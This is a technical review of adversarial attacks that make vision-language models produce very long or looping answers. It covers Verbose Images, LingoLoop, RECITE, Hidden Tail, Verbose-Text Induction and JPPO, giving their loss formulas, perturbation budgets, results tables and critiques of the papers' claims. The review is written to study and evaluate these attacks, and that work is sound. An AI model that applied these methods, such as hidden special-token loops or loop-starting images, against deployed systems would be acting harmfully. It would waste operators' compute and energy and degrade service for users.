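Optimising one verbose image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and 67,000 joules on the A100. Each use of the image then added about 304 joules to the energy needed to generate the answer, so it had to be used about 220 times before it wasted more energy than it took to make. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to send many copies of the same image.

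Running fewer optimisation steps makes the attack more energy-efficient. An image optimised for 100 steps instead of 1,000 made the model generate 70 tokens rather than 227, but took only a tenth of the energy to make. After about 56 uses, the extra energy it made the model consume would equal the energy used to create it. An attacker concerned with total energy would therefore stop early, while one who needed each request to be as slow as possible would run all 1,000 steps.

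### What the long answers contain

Users would often notice that something was wrong with these answers. BLIP's caption for one clean photograph was a cat looking at a television screen. Its caption for the verbose version begins with a cat that has a bear on its neck "in the form of a mini guitar" and continues with dogs, trucks and pizzas. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, however, which use a stronger language model, produced fluent and mostly plausible text.

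BLIP-2's captions for verbose images scored 0.026 on BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words. Its captions scored 0.298 under the sponge-style loss and 0.012 under NICGSlowDown. Length alone accounts for much of the low score for verbose images, because a text of 227 tokens can share only a small fraction of its words with a one-sentence caption.

Gu and colleagues describe the answers as repetitive, although the diversity loss should discourage repetition. Most of the examples that Gao and colleagues print keep introducing new things, but one 552-token answer from MiniGPT-4, apparently to a verbose image, repeats several sentences almost word for word.

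### Spread attention and invented objects

To investigate what happens inside the models, Gao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence an output. The marked area was mostly the object named in the caption for clean photographs, but spread over the whole picture for verbose images. They conjecture that this unfocused attention is connected with the longer answers, but they show it only in example pictures and do not measure it.

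Verbose Images measures invented objects using two scores known as CHAIR. One is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and the other is the share of answers that mention at least one such object. The table gives both scores for MS-COCO, first for clean photographs and then for verbose images.

| Model | Invented share of mentioned objects | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
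| BLIP | 11% → 80% | 13% → 84% |
| BLIP-2 | 12% → 52% | 11% → 35% |
| InstructBLIP | 24% → 56% | 38% → 75% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 19% → 47% | 20% → 52% |

The segmentation model SEEM supplied the list of objects in each picture, so some of the objects counted as invented may be real ones that it failed to detect. These errors would affect clean photographs too and cannot account for increases of this size.

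Gao and colleagues compared long answers to verbose images with short answers to clean ones, so their results don't show whether the attack causes the inventions directly or whether they come with any long answer. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues came closer to a control in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026). They gave InstructBLIP, also with Vicuna-7B, ordinary MS-COCO photographs and asked for either short or detailed captions. In the short captions, 2 to 5 per cent of the objects mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 26 to 27 per cent in the detailed ones. About 60 per cent of the detailed captions contained at least one invented object.

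Length alone could therefore explain much of the rise in the share of InstructBLIP answers that contained an invented object, which reached 75 per cent under attack. It explains less of the rise in the share of mentioned objects that were invented, which reached 56 per cent, about twice the figure for ordinary detailed captions. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods to determine which objects were in the images. The effect of length also varies by model. mPLUG-Owl, the other model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, invented about a quarter of the objects it mentioned, whether they asked for short or long captions.

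Attention can also be spread out without an attack. For *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) had three models, including MiniGPT-4, describe 500 ordinary MS-COCO photographs. Invented objects appeared mostly late in the answers, and the models' attention was spread out when they named them. These objects appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the pictures to about a third of their area or put a partial description into the prompt. The researchers conclude that a model starts to invent objects when it runs out of recognisable things to describe, and that length matters mainly because a longer answer is more likely to reach that point.

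The same could happen with a verbose image. Once the losses keep the model writing past its usual caption, it has to produce more text even if it has nothing left to describe. Diffuse attention and invented objects would then be effects of the longer answer and would not explain how the pixels delay its end. But in BLIP's description of the cat, a bear appears in the first sentence, before the model could have run out of material. The uncertainty loss probably contributes, since it makes unlikely words more probable at every position, including the first.

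The attention maps also do not explain why verbose images lengthened MiniGPT-4's answers sevenfold and InstructBLIP's only twofold. Gao and colleagues suggest differences in architecture, training and number of parameters. The number of parameters is the least likely of these, because both models use the same seven-billion-parameter language model.

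## Images that make the model repeat itself, 2025

Verbose Images lengthens answers by pushing the model towards unusual, varied text. On BLIP-2, the average answer was still less than half the output cap. Repetition can make answers much longer because it requires no new material. Three attacks from the summer of 2025 exploit this: LingoLoop (June), RECITE (July, at first called RECALLED) and Hidden Tail (August). Like Verbose Images, all three use projected gradient descent and require access to the model's weights.

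### Where answers tend to end

A model is much more likely to end its answer after some kinds of word than after others. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LingoLoop Attack* by having four models each describe 10,000 ordinary photographs. At every step they recorded the probability that the next token would be the end-of-sequence token (EOS), and they grouped these probabilities by the part of speech of the preceding token. In all four models, EOS was most likely after punctuation marks and similar closing tokens, and unlikely after adjectives and adverbs, which are usually followed by another word.

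LingoLoop turns these averages into weights. Let p(t) be the average EOS probability after a token of type t. The weight at position i is

w_i = (p(t_{i−1}) + 10⁻¹⁰) · 10⁵

where t_{i−1} is the type of the preceding token. The factor 10⁵ brings the tiny averages up to a usable size. The first loss is the weighted average of the EOS probabilities f_i(EOS) over an answer of N tokens:

L_LPS = (1/N) · Σ w_i · f_i(EOS)

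Verbose Images weights every position equally, whereas LingoLoop gives far more weight to the position after a full stop than to one after an adjective.

Weighting by part of speech helped, but not by much. On 100 MS-COCO photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B normally writes 68 tokens. With a cap of 1,024, suppressing EOS with equal weights raised this to 844, and the part-of-speech weights raised it to 927. The gain may be small because the EOS gradient is close to zero wherever the EOS probability is, so even with equal weights, the positions where EOS is more likely have the most influence.

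The 844-token result is more surprising because Verbose Images reached only 328 tokens on the same photographs with the same number of steps, although its objective also contains an equally weighted EOS term. Verbose Images adds uncertainty and diversity losses, which encourage varied text. Those two losses had raised the average on BLIP-2 from 119 tokens to 227, but they seem to have reduced it on this newer model.

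### Shrinking the hidden states

LingoLoop's other loss works against variety. For each output token k, Fu and colleagues take the length of its hidden state h at every layer l and average over the L layers:

r_k = (1/L) · Σ ‖h_k,l‖₂

L_Rep = (λ_rep / N) · Σ r_k

Minimising L_Rep makes the vectors shorter, whereas the diversity loss in Verbose Images favours longer vectors because they raise its nuclear norm. Fu and colleagues reason that short vectors limit how much the internal states can differ, and that a model whose internal state hardly changes will repeat itself.

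To test this, they took batches of 20 pictures and replaced more and more of the clean pictures with loop-inducing ones. As the share of loop-inducing pictures rose, the average magnitude of the hidden states fell, and answers became longer and more repetitive. This links looping answers to smaller hidden states but doesn't show that one causes the other, because the average of any property that differs between the two kinds of picture would also shift as the mix changed.

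The ablation is better evidence that shrinking the hidden states lengthens answers. L_Rep alone, with no term for the EOS token, raised the average answer from 68 tokens to 562. Adding it to the weighted EOS loss raised the average from 927 to 964, and adding momentum, which carries the gradients of earlier steps into the next one, raised it to 1,024. Answers were capped at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for improvement, so these last figures are weak evidence of how much each part contributes.

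The full objective balances the two losses in much the same way as Verbose Images:

L = α · L_LPS + λ(t) · L_Rep, with λ(t) = |L_LPS| / |L_Rep| / (10 ln t − 20)

Here α is a fixed scale and t is the step number. In the printed formula, the constant λ_rep can't affect the result, because λ(t) divides by L_Rep, which cancels it. But Fu and colleagues report that answers grew longer as they raised λ_rep to 0.5 and shorter beyond that, so their code presumably differs from the formula.

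At each step, the model writes an answer to the current picture, and the program labels the answer's parts of speech, computes both losses and changes the pixels by one brightness level. This continues for 300 steps or until the answer reaches the length cap. The perturbation budget is the usual 8 levels.

### How close LingoLoop gets to the cap

Fu and colleagues tested 200 photographs from each of MS-COCO and ImageNet with greedy decoding and a cap of 1,024 tokens. The table gives average tokens, seconds and joules for MS-COCO.

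| Model and GPU | Clean photograph | Verbose image | LingoLoop image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, V100 | 86 / 4.9 / 429 | 332 / 17.8 / 1,242 | 1,002 / 57.3 / 3,152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RTX 3090 | 67 / 2.2 / 430 | 395 / 13.1 / 2,682 | 1,020 / 32.9 / 7,091 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, H100 | 89 / 1.8 / 445 | 346 / 7.0 / 1,738 | 798 / 15.2 / 3,840 |
| InternVL3-8B, H100 | 76 / 1.4 / 379 | 362 / 6.4 / 1,810 | 554 / 9.7 / 2,772 |

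Fu and colleagues' claim that the attack drives models to their limits holds for only two of the four models. The other two fell short, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaging 78 per cent of the cap and InternVL3-8B 54 per cent. The ImageNet results were similar. The paper's text also describes InstructBLIP's 11.7-fold rise in time as a rise in energy. Energy rose 7.4-fold, less than time, because average power was lower during the long answers.

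The comparison somewhat understates the effect of Verbose Images, which ran for 300 steps instead of its usual 1,000. LingoLoop's results held up well when Ni and colleagues ran it again in 2026 with greedy decoding and a 512-token cap. Answers on MS-COCO images averaged 502 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 495 on InstructBLIP.

### Giving the model the start of a loop

LingoLoop makes the model unlikely to stop and makes repetition easy, but doesn't specify what the model will repeat. *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RECITE, an attack that does. (This Gao is not the first author of *Verbose Images*.) The attacker writes the beginning of a loop and adjusts the image until the model produces it.

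First, the model describes the clean photograph, and the attacker keeps the text before the first punctuation mark. The attacker then uses this opening to build one of two targets. If the opening is "The picture shows a field of flowers", the word-level target is the opening followed by five more copies of its last word, "flowers", and the sentence-level target is the whole opening written five times.

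If the target consists of the tokens a₁ to a_n, the loss is, in essence,

L = −Σ log P(a_i | image, prompt, a₁, …, a_{i−1})

A low loss means that the model assigns a high probability to each target token, given the image and the target tokens before it. Because the target supplies those earlier tokens, the model doesn't have to generate a full answer at every optimisation step, as it must in LingoLoop. The optimisation therefore takes only 15 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 34 for the 7B version, compared with 1,760 and 3,312 seconds for a method that searches for text prompts with a similar effect.

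The loss contains no EOS term, and the target does not specify what follows the fifth repetition, so the attack relies on the model to continue the pattern.

Gao and colleagues used 50 ImageNet photographs and seven models. After 1,000 rounds of optimisation, they checked whether each picture made the model loop within a 500-token limit.

| Model | Clean answer (tokens) | Success, last word repeated | Success, whole opening repeated |
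|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63 | 100% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 197 | 90% | 36% |
| LLaVA-7B | 40 | 98% | 38% |
| LLaVA-13B | 34 | 78% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 39 | 98% | 72% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 38 | 96% | 64% |

Within each family, the larger models were somewhat harder to attack. Getting a model to repeat a single word worked far better than getting it to repeat the opening, probably because the image has to raise the probability of fewer unlikely tokens.

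With the limit raised to 2,048 tokens, answers to the word-level attack averaged between 2,021 and 2,048 tokens. These averages must exclude the failures, because 22 per cent of the pictures failed the 500-token check on LLaVA-13B, and an average over all 50 could hardly exceed 1,700. By the same arithmetic, the sentence-level attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B would average less than 1,200 tokens over all the pictures, but the reported average is 2,048.

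The abstract reports a 26-fold increase in response latency, but in the body of the paper this figure refers to output length. Response time on an A4000, a 16 GB workstation GPU, rose by a factor of 31 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 55 on LLaVA-7B and only 6 on InstructBLIP-7B. InstructBLIP already took 191 seconds to generate about 39 tokens for clean images, so most of that time must have been fixed overhead.

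Average memory use rose by 8.7 percentage points on LLaVA-7B but by only 0.4 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Most of the difference comes from the size of the KV cache. LLaVA-7B stores keys and values for 32 heads in each of 32 layers, which takes 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers but stores keys and values for only 2 heads in each, which takes 72 MiB for the same number of tokens.

RECITE makes small changes to an image, altering each value by at most 0.02 after preprocessing has scaled the values to between −1 and 1. That is two or three brightness levels out of 255 if the scaled range covers all of them. Gao and colleagues showed 40 people pictures altered by the attack, by white noise and by compression, and asked which looked most like an attack. The participants chose the RECITE picture 7 per cent of the time.

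### Why a loop keeps going

Five repetitions are enough to start a loop of two thousand tokens because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Most research on this effect concerns text-only models. Zhang and colleagues' survey of this research cites a 2022 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that once a model begins to repeat itself, the probability of the same content rises quickly.

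One cause is copying by induction heads, parts of a language model's attention system that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This is useful in normal text, where names and phrases recur. But after "flowers flowers", an induction head makes a third "flowers" more likely, because "flowers" followed "flowers" before. Each repetition adds another example of the same continuation. None of these examples ends in EOS, so copying does not make the model more likely to stop.

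Zhang and colleagues also cite Hiraoka and Inui (2025), who located neurons linked to repetition. Those in the middle layers detect a repeated pattern, and those in higher layers strengthen the copying. The tendency to repeat seems to come from training. Researchers have tried to reduce it by penalising repeated text during training, or by excluding tokens that an induction head could have predicted from the training loss.

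Uncertainty can also trigger repetition. According to the survey, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) describe repetition as a fallback for a model that can't find a plausible continuation. The uncertainty loss in Verbose Images may have triggered this fallback in MiniGPT-4, which might explain why one of its long answers repeated whole sentences even though the attack also rewards varied text.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers understand these mechanisms much less well in multimodal models, but the RECITE experiments show the same behaviour there. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues added the repeated text to the user's prompt instead of optimising the picture. Repeating the last word three times caused endless output in 10 to 88 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and repeating it ten times did so in 50 to 100 per cent. The repeated text alone can therefore sustain a loop,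 and the altered pixels may only be needed to start it.

This also explains why five repetitions made a better target than ten. More repetitions make a stronger loop, but the image first has to make the model produce all of them. Going from five to ten lowered the sentence-level attack's success rate on six of the seven models, including from 44 to 6 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Another experiment followed loops that had already lasted 500 tokens. More than 95 per cent continued to 2,048 tokens, although only about half of LLaVA-13B's sentence-level loops did. If the chance of leaving a loop is the same at every token, and 95 per cent of loops continue from 500 to 2,048 tokens, the chance of leaving is about 1 in 30,000 per token.

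Gao and colleagues also tracked token probabilities during a loop. The repeated token remained the most likely, its probability tended to rise, and its lead over the second most likely token widened. Random sampling therefore almost always picks the same token again. Penalising repeated tokens did not help much either, partly because close variants also became more likely, such as "flower" when the model was repeating "flowers".

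All this evidence is about behaviour and does not identify the heads or neurons responsible in a VLM. But the part of a VLM that writes the answer is usually a text model with some further training, so the cause of the repetition is probably similar to that in text models.

### Repetition that the user cannot see

*Hidden Tail* describes an attack that hides the repetition, so the user sees a normal answer instead of an obviously faulty screen full of "flowers". The attack makes the model repeat special tokens, which are in its vocabulary alongside ordinary words and mark such things as the start of a turn in the conversation or the position of an object in the picture. Interfaces usually remove these tokens before displaying the answer, but they take the model as long to generate as any others.

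The attacker in this scenario posts pictures online, where other people find them and ask a model about them, so the attack has to work with questions the attacker doesn't know. For each picture, the researchers had GPT-4o write 60 questions. They built the attack using 40 of these questions and the target model's answers for the clean picture, and kept the other 20 questions for testing.

The target is the model's normal answer, r₁ to r_K, followed by M = 1,024 copies of one special token s. Three losses steer the model towards it:

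L_sem = −(1/K) · Σ log P(r_i), over the K positions of the answer

L_spe = −(1/M) · Σ log P(s), over the M positions of the tail

L_eos = (1/(K+M)) · Σ z_i(EOS), over all positions

Here z_i(EOS) is the EOS token's raw score at position i. L_sem keeps the visible answer correct, L_spe produces the tail, and L_eos prevents the response from ending early. Each step uses one of the 40 questions, chosen at random.

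The weights adapt during the optimisation so that losses that fall more slowly get more weight. This adaptation probably makes little difference, because with the published settings, a loss that doesn't change gets a weight of 0.34 when two other losses that each fall by a tenth in the same step get 0.33 each.

The experiments used 10 MS-COCO images, with 5,000 optimisation steps per image. Decoding was greedy, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual budget. GPT-4.1-mini rated the visible text on a scale of 1 to 5.

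| Model and picture | All tokens | Visible tokens | Seconds | Answers reaching the cap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clean | 80 | 79 | 2.7 | 0% | 4.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Verbose Images | 475 | 474 | 20.9 | 15% | 4.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Hidden Tail | 1,543 | 160 | 49.4 | 72% | 4.75 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, clean | 324 | 323 | 12.9 | 3% | 4.67 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, Verbose Images | 1,224 | 1,220 | 62.8 | 52% | 2.34 |
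| MiMo-VL-7B, Hidden Tail | 1,831 | 468 | 73.2 | 84% | 4.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, clean | 212 | 211 | 14.3 | 0% | 4.09 |
| Gemma3-4B, Verbose Images | 1,079 | 1,043 | 79.1 | 45% | 1.59 |
| Gemma3-4B, Hidden Tail | 1,495 | 298 | 100.0 | 68% | 3.68 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the visible answer was as good as the answer to the clean image but twice as long. The tail probably did not cause the extra length, because an image optimised with L_sem alone produced answers of about the same length. On the other two models, quality fell somewhat, though far less than under Verbose Images.

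The choice of special token matters little. The results above are for the token that opens a turn. On Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers also tried six tokens that mark objects and regions of the picture. Across all seven special tokens, answers averaged 1,715 tokens, of which 165 were visible. The token that opens the coordinates of a four-sided region was the most effective, with answers averaging 1,844 tokens and 89 per cent of them reaching the cap.

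None of the three losses works alone; each left the answers at between 159 and 207 tokens. L_spe fails even though it directly rewards the tail, probably because it puts too little pressure on the one step where the model would normally end its answer. Only the first of its 1,024 positions concerns the switch from the answer to the tail. At all the others, the context already ends in a special token, and the model only has to continue.

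Combining L_spe with L_eos gave 1,555 tokens, but the visible answers shrank to 53 tokens and their quality fell to 1.84. Combining L_sem with L_eos gave 845 tokens, nearly all of them visible. Without a target for the tail, suppressing EOS only produced rambling text in ordinary words.

In the tests reported in *Hidden Tail*, many of the loops ended on their own, although the paper describes the tail as a loop that only an external limit can stop. When the cap was 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, the share of Qwen2.5-VL answers that reached it fell from 72 to 52 per cent, so more than a quarter of the answers that reached 2,048 tokens stopped before 4,096. Using random sampling instead of greedy decoding also weakened the attack on this model, from 1,543 tokens to 1,076. The images had almost no effect on other models, including the 3B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

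### Hidden Tail under a small budget

The hidden tail depends on the large perturbation budget. The next table shows the average number of tokens at each budget in the researchers' own tests, with the share of answers that reached the cap in brackets.

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiMo-VL-7B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 164 (0%) | 604 (1%) | 290 (0%) |
| 16/255 | 748 (29%) | 1,486 (66%) | 343 (3%) |
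| 32/255 | 1,008 (44%) | 1,655 (73%) | 1,255 (55%) |
| 64/255 | 1,543 (72%) | 1,831 (84%) | 1,495 (68%) |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the answers were longer than normal, but all the extra text was visible. The researchers argue that even changes of 64/255 are hard to notice. They apply the limit to the image values after preprocessing, where 64/255 can correspond to a change of fewer than 64 brightness levels.

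Ni and colleagues tested Hidden Tail again in an appendix to their 2026 paper on joint attacks. They used a budget of 8/255, random sampling and a cap of 512 tokens. The table gives average visible words and seconds on MS-COCO.

| Model | Clean | Hidden Tail | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8 / 0.4 | 52 / 2.3 | 212 / 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 / 4.6 | 131 / 6.5 | 252 / 10.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 86 / 6.7 | 139 / 8.1 | 233 / 11.8 |
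| InstructBLIP | 50 / 3.7 | 86 / 8.0 | 130 / 10.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 53 / 3.8 | 104 / 8.0 | 314 / 21.6 |

Under these conditions, Hidden Tail was weaker than Verbose Images on every model. The attack hides most of its output, which a count of visible words would miss, but the times lead to the same conclusion. A long invisible tail would have raised the time much more than the number of words, yet time grew clearly faster only on InstructBLIP, where it roughly doubled while the words increased by 71 per cent.

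An image can make a model loop without a large perturbation budget. Hidden Tail's budget of 64/255 is about twelve times RECITE's limit of 0.02, and both apply to preprocessed values. However, RECITE only has to work with one prompt and does not try to keep the answer normal. Hidden Tail seems to need the larger budget because it has to work with unknown questions and have the model answer them properly before the loop begins.

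### Verbosity and drift

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of excessive output. In overthinking, the answer stays on the task and can still end normally, but it contains needless detail or reasoning. In unbounded drift, the text is no longer controlled by the task or by the model's normal tendency to stop, as in a loop. Length does not determine which kind an output is. If an answer starts as one kind and becomes the other, they classify it by what mainly keeps it going.

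They count LingoLoop and RECITE as drift, and Verbose Images and Hidden Tail as overthinking. By their own definitions, Hidden Tail belongs with drift, because although its visible answer stays on the task, most of its output is a loop of markers unrelated to the question. Verbose Images is a mixed case, since InstructBLIP's long descriptions were mostly plausible, while BLIP's caption went from a cat to trucks and pizzas.

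Raising the output cap is a practical way to tell a loop from a long answer that can still end normally. The long answer should stop growing once the cap is high enough, whereas a loop continues until it reaches the cap. Fu and colleagues tried four caps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 100 MS-COCO photographs.

| Output cap | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 179 | 256 |
| 512 | 252 | 512 |
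| 1,024 | 328 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 635 | 2,048 |

An average equal to the cap means that all 100 LingoLoop answers reached it. The Verbose Images answers averaged 70 per cent of the smallest cap and 31 per cent of the largest, so many ended before reaching it. But their average length nearly doubled between the last two caps, so some had presumably started looping too. With the cap relaxed further, Fu and colleagues report LingoLoop answers up to 367 times as long as clean ones, which would be about 25,000 tokens for a clean answer of 68.

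## Attacks that use the prompt as well as the image, late 2025 to 2026

The main attacks so far alter only the image and leave the user's question unchanged. But the question also has a large effect on response length. In the Jetson test, one model produced 398 tokens or 3 for the same photographs, depending on what Zhan and colleagues asked. Two later methods make use of this. Verbose-Text Induction, from November 2025, searches for a text that makes a model write at length and then builds an image with the same effect. Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization (JPPO), from September 2026, sends an altered image and an altered prompt together.

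### Turning a prompt into a picture

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* that an EOS loss like the one in Verbose Images, computed from a single pass through the model, can't account for the rest of the answer, because each token depends on the ones the model picked before it. They wanted to reward length itself, but length has no gradient, so they begin with a search over text, which doesn't need one.

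In the first stage, a small language model, GPT-2 XL, proposes a prompt. The target model receives this text where the visual tokens would normally go, followed by an ordinary question, and writes an answer. The reward is the number of tokens in the answer. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains GPT-2 XL to propose prompts with higher rewards, until one of them makes the answer reach the output cap.

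Text can replace a picture here because a word's embedding, the vector that the language model takes as input, has the same form as a visual token. The number of vectors must also match. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use 32 visual tokens per picture, so Luo and colleagues repeat the first few tokens of the prompt, for example the first two, until they fill all 32 places.

The second stage changes the pixels until the picture's visual tokens resemble these embeddings. Let c_i be the cosine similarity between visual token i and the text embedding in the same place, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is

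L = −mean(c_i) + α · sd(c_i)

where sd is the standard deviation and α is 0.8. The first term pulls the picture towards the text, and the other keeps a few positions from lagging behind the rest. Luo and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent with momentum and the usual budget of 8 brightness levels.

These steps use the image encoder, the small network that connects it to the language model, and target embeddings from a table inside the language model. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't have the language model's weights, which is not quite right because that table is part of the weights.

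Once the image is ready, the attacker no longer needs the prompt. The image goes to the model with "Please describe this picture.", followed by "Answer:" for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. An attacker could therefore post the picture online for other people to upload, but it is uncertain whether it would still work with their questions. The search rewarded long responses to one particular question, and Luo and colleagues tested each model with only that question, whereas the Hidden Tail researchers set aside 20 unseen questions to test each picture.

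The tests used 100 MS-COCO photographs, greedy decoding and a cap of 1,024 tokens. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model | Clean | Verbose Images | Verbose-Text Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8 | 933 | 1,024 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 1,004 | 1,014 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 108 | 519 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 158 | 809 | 1,024 |

The "ten thousand words" in the title is a play on the proverb about pictures, not a test result, since no answer could exceed 1,024 tokens. Luo and colleagues report answers from 6.5 times (Qwen2-VL) to 122 times (BLIP-2) the clean length, but these multiples are in effect the cap divided by the length of a clean answer. InstructBLIP's multiple of 87 is also partly due to the question. Its clean answers averaged 12 tokens here but 64 in the original tests of Verbose Images, probably because "Answer:" invites a short reply.

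The comparison with Verbose Images supports the objection to EOS losses on only two of the four models, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, where the new method clearly did better. On BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, Verbose Images came close to the cap with 5,000 steps, so there was little room for improvement.

Short repeated texts made the best targets. Every text the researchers compared could drive the answer to the length cap when used in place of the image. Once converted into images, a two-token text repeated 16 times produced answers averaging 1,014 tokens, while a 32-token text without repetition averaged 883. Luo and colleagues suggest that images match repetitive text more easily because images are themselves repetitive. The repeated target also resembles the repeated words that RECITE uses to start a loop, so copying may also contribute to the longer answers.

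Smaller budgets weakened the attack. Answers averaged 380 tokens with a budget of 2 and 793 with a budget of 4. At the usual budget of 8, the LPIPS difference from the original picture was 0.114, about three times the 0.036 that Gao and colleagues reported for Verbose Images on BLIP-2. The changes may therefore be easier to see.

### Changing pixels and words in turn

In JPPO, the attacker uploads a photograph with a visible text prompt of up to 200 words. Ni and colleagues optimise both. Only the pixels have gradients, so they extend the text by drawing on the model's own answers instead.

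The first stage runs for 100 rounds and keeps three collections of phrases, which describe visual details, the positions of objects and the scene as a whole. Each collection is active for a third of the stage. In every round, the program merges all three into a prompt of at most 150 words, computes the losses for the prompt and current image, and changes the pixels by one brightness level within the usual budget. The model then writes an answer, and the program measures the answer's length and the time and energy used to generate it. Finally, the program splits the answer into short phrases and adds a phrase to the active collection if it has enough new words.

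The second stage runs another 100 rounds, starting from the picture and prompt that used the most energy in the first. The attack now uses a single prompt of at most 200 words and extends it with phrases from each new answer. The final prompt is largely a list of phrases about the picture from the model's earlier answers.

Three losses guide the pixels. The first is

L_eos = (1/n) · Σ w_i · q_i

where q_i is the probability of EOS at position i of the input, n is the number of positions, and the weight w_i falls from 10 at the start to 2 at the end. Earlier attacks suppressed EOS within the answer, but this loss is computed before the answer begins. Only the last input position predicts a token that the model will actually write, and it has the smallest weight, so any effect on later parts of the answer must be indirect.

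L_align = (1/m) · Σ cos(v_i, p_i)

Here v_1 to v_m are the vectors for the picture, and p_1 to p_m are the vectors for the prompt, averaged down to the same number of vectors. Minimising this loss pushes the picture and prompt vectors apart. Verbose-Text Induction instead pulls the picture towards a text other than the prompt.

L_bot = MSE(ψ(Z), H) + 0.1 · Var(Z), with Z = φ(H)

H stands for the model's final hidden states. A fixed random projection φ compresses them to a tenth of their size, and another, ψ, expands them again. The loss is low when the expanded states are close to the originals and the compressed values vary little. Ni and colleagues say this loss helped in practice but don't claim to know why. When each of the three losses was used alone, this one worked best on three of the five models, and the EOS loss worked best on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

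JPPO keeps the picture and prompt with the highest measured energy from either stage, so the attacker does not necessarily use the last of the 200 pictures. In 32 per cent of runs, the selected pair came from the first stage. Energy here means a power reading at the end of the answer multiplied by the time taken. Ni and colleagues then measured the selected pair again, which removes the effect of one lucky random answer. JPPO still had the advantage of choosing among 200 measured candidates, which the competing attacks did not have.

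### Time and energy on five models

The main tests ran on an RTX 3090 graphics card and used 1,000 photographs each from MS-COCO and ImageNet, with nucleus sampling and a cap of 512 tokens. The table gives seconds and joules per answer for MS-COCO, then how much JPPO increased time and energy on both datasets.

| Model | Clean | Verbose Images | JPPO | Amplification, MS-COCO | Amplification, ImageNet |
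|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.4 / 67 | 12.1 / 1,433 | 19.6 / 2,324 | 46.6 / 34.5 | 36.7 / 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 / 946 | 10.9 / 2,898 | 24.0 / 5,459 | 5.2 / 5.8 | 4.7 / 5.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.7 / 1,578 | 11.8 / 3,220 | 27.5 / 6,520 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7 / 618 | 10.7 / 1,531 | 17.6 / 3,476 | 4.8 / 5.6 | 4.8 / 5.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.8 / 791 | 21.6 / 4,252 | 23.6 / 5,379 | 6.2 / 6.8 | 5.3 / 5.3 |

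JPPO caused higher latency and energy use than Verbose Images on every model, but on MiniGPT-4 the difference in latency was only 10 per cent. The abstract's figures for BLIP-2, over 36.6 times the latency and 32.7 times the energy, are for ImageNet, and the MS-COCO figures are higher. The increase was larger on BLIP-2 than on the other models because its clean request contains no text and yields a caption of about eight words. On the other four models, whose clean prompts ask for a description, JPPO multiplied energy use by 4 to 7.

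The method takes 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for Verbose Images, but it isn't always faster because the model generates a full answer in every round. Building one attack took 582 seconds on BLIP-2, compared with 316 for Verbose Images, and 3,355 seconds on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 4,814.

The BLIP-2 result may be somewhat high. Ni and colleagues tried ten combinations of prompt limits for the two stages. The default limits of 150 and 200 words gave answers of 373 words on MS-COCO, while the other nine combinations averaged 298. Allowing 200 words in both stages gave 258. Nothing in the method suggests that the default should do so much better than similar limits, so some of its lead is probably chance. With a limit of 50 words in both stages, JPPO still produced answers of 338 words and used 87 per cent as much energy as with the default, so the attack doesn't depend on a long prompt.

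### A long prompt and a request for a long answer

To rule out prompt length as the explanation, Ni and colleagues also sent clean photographs with a fixed neutral text of similar length. On MS-COCO, adding this text multiplied energy use by 2.0 for BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, 1.4 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, but lowered it by 10 per cent for InstructBLIP.

This shows that a long prompt doesn't by itself produce a long answer. But it is a weak control for the prompt's content, because the neutral text says that "a simple account of the scene is enough", warns against narrative expansion and ends by saying that nothing specific is required. A better comparison would be a clean photograph with a plain request for the longest possible description, which Ni and colleagues did not try.

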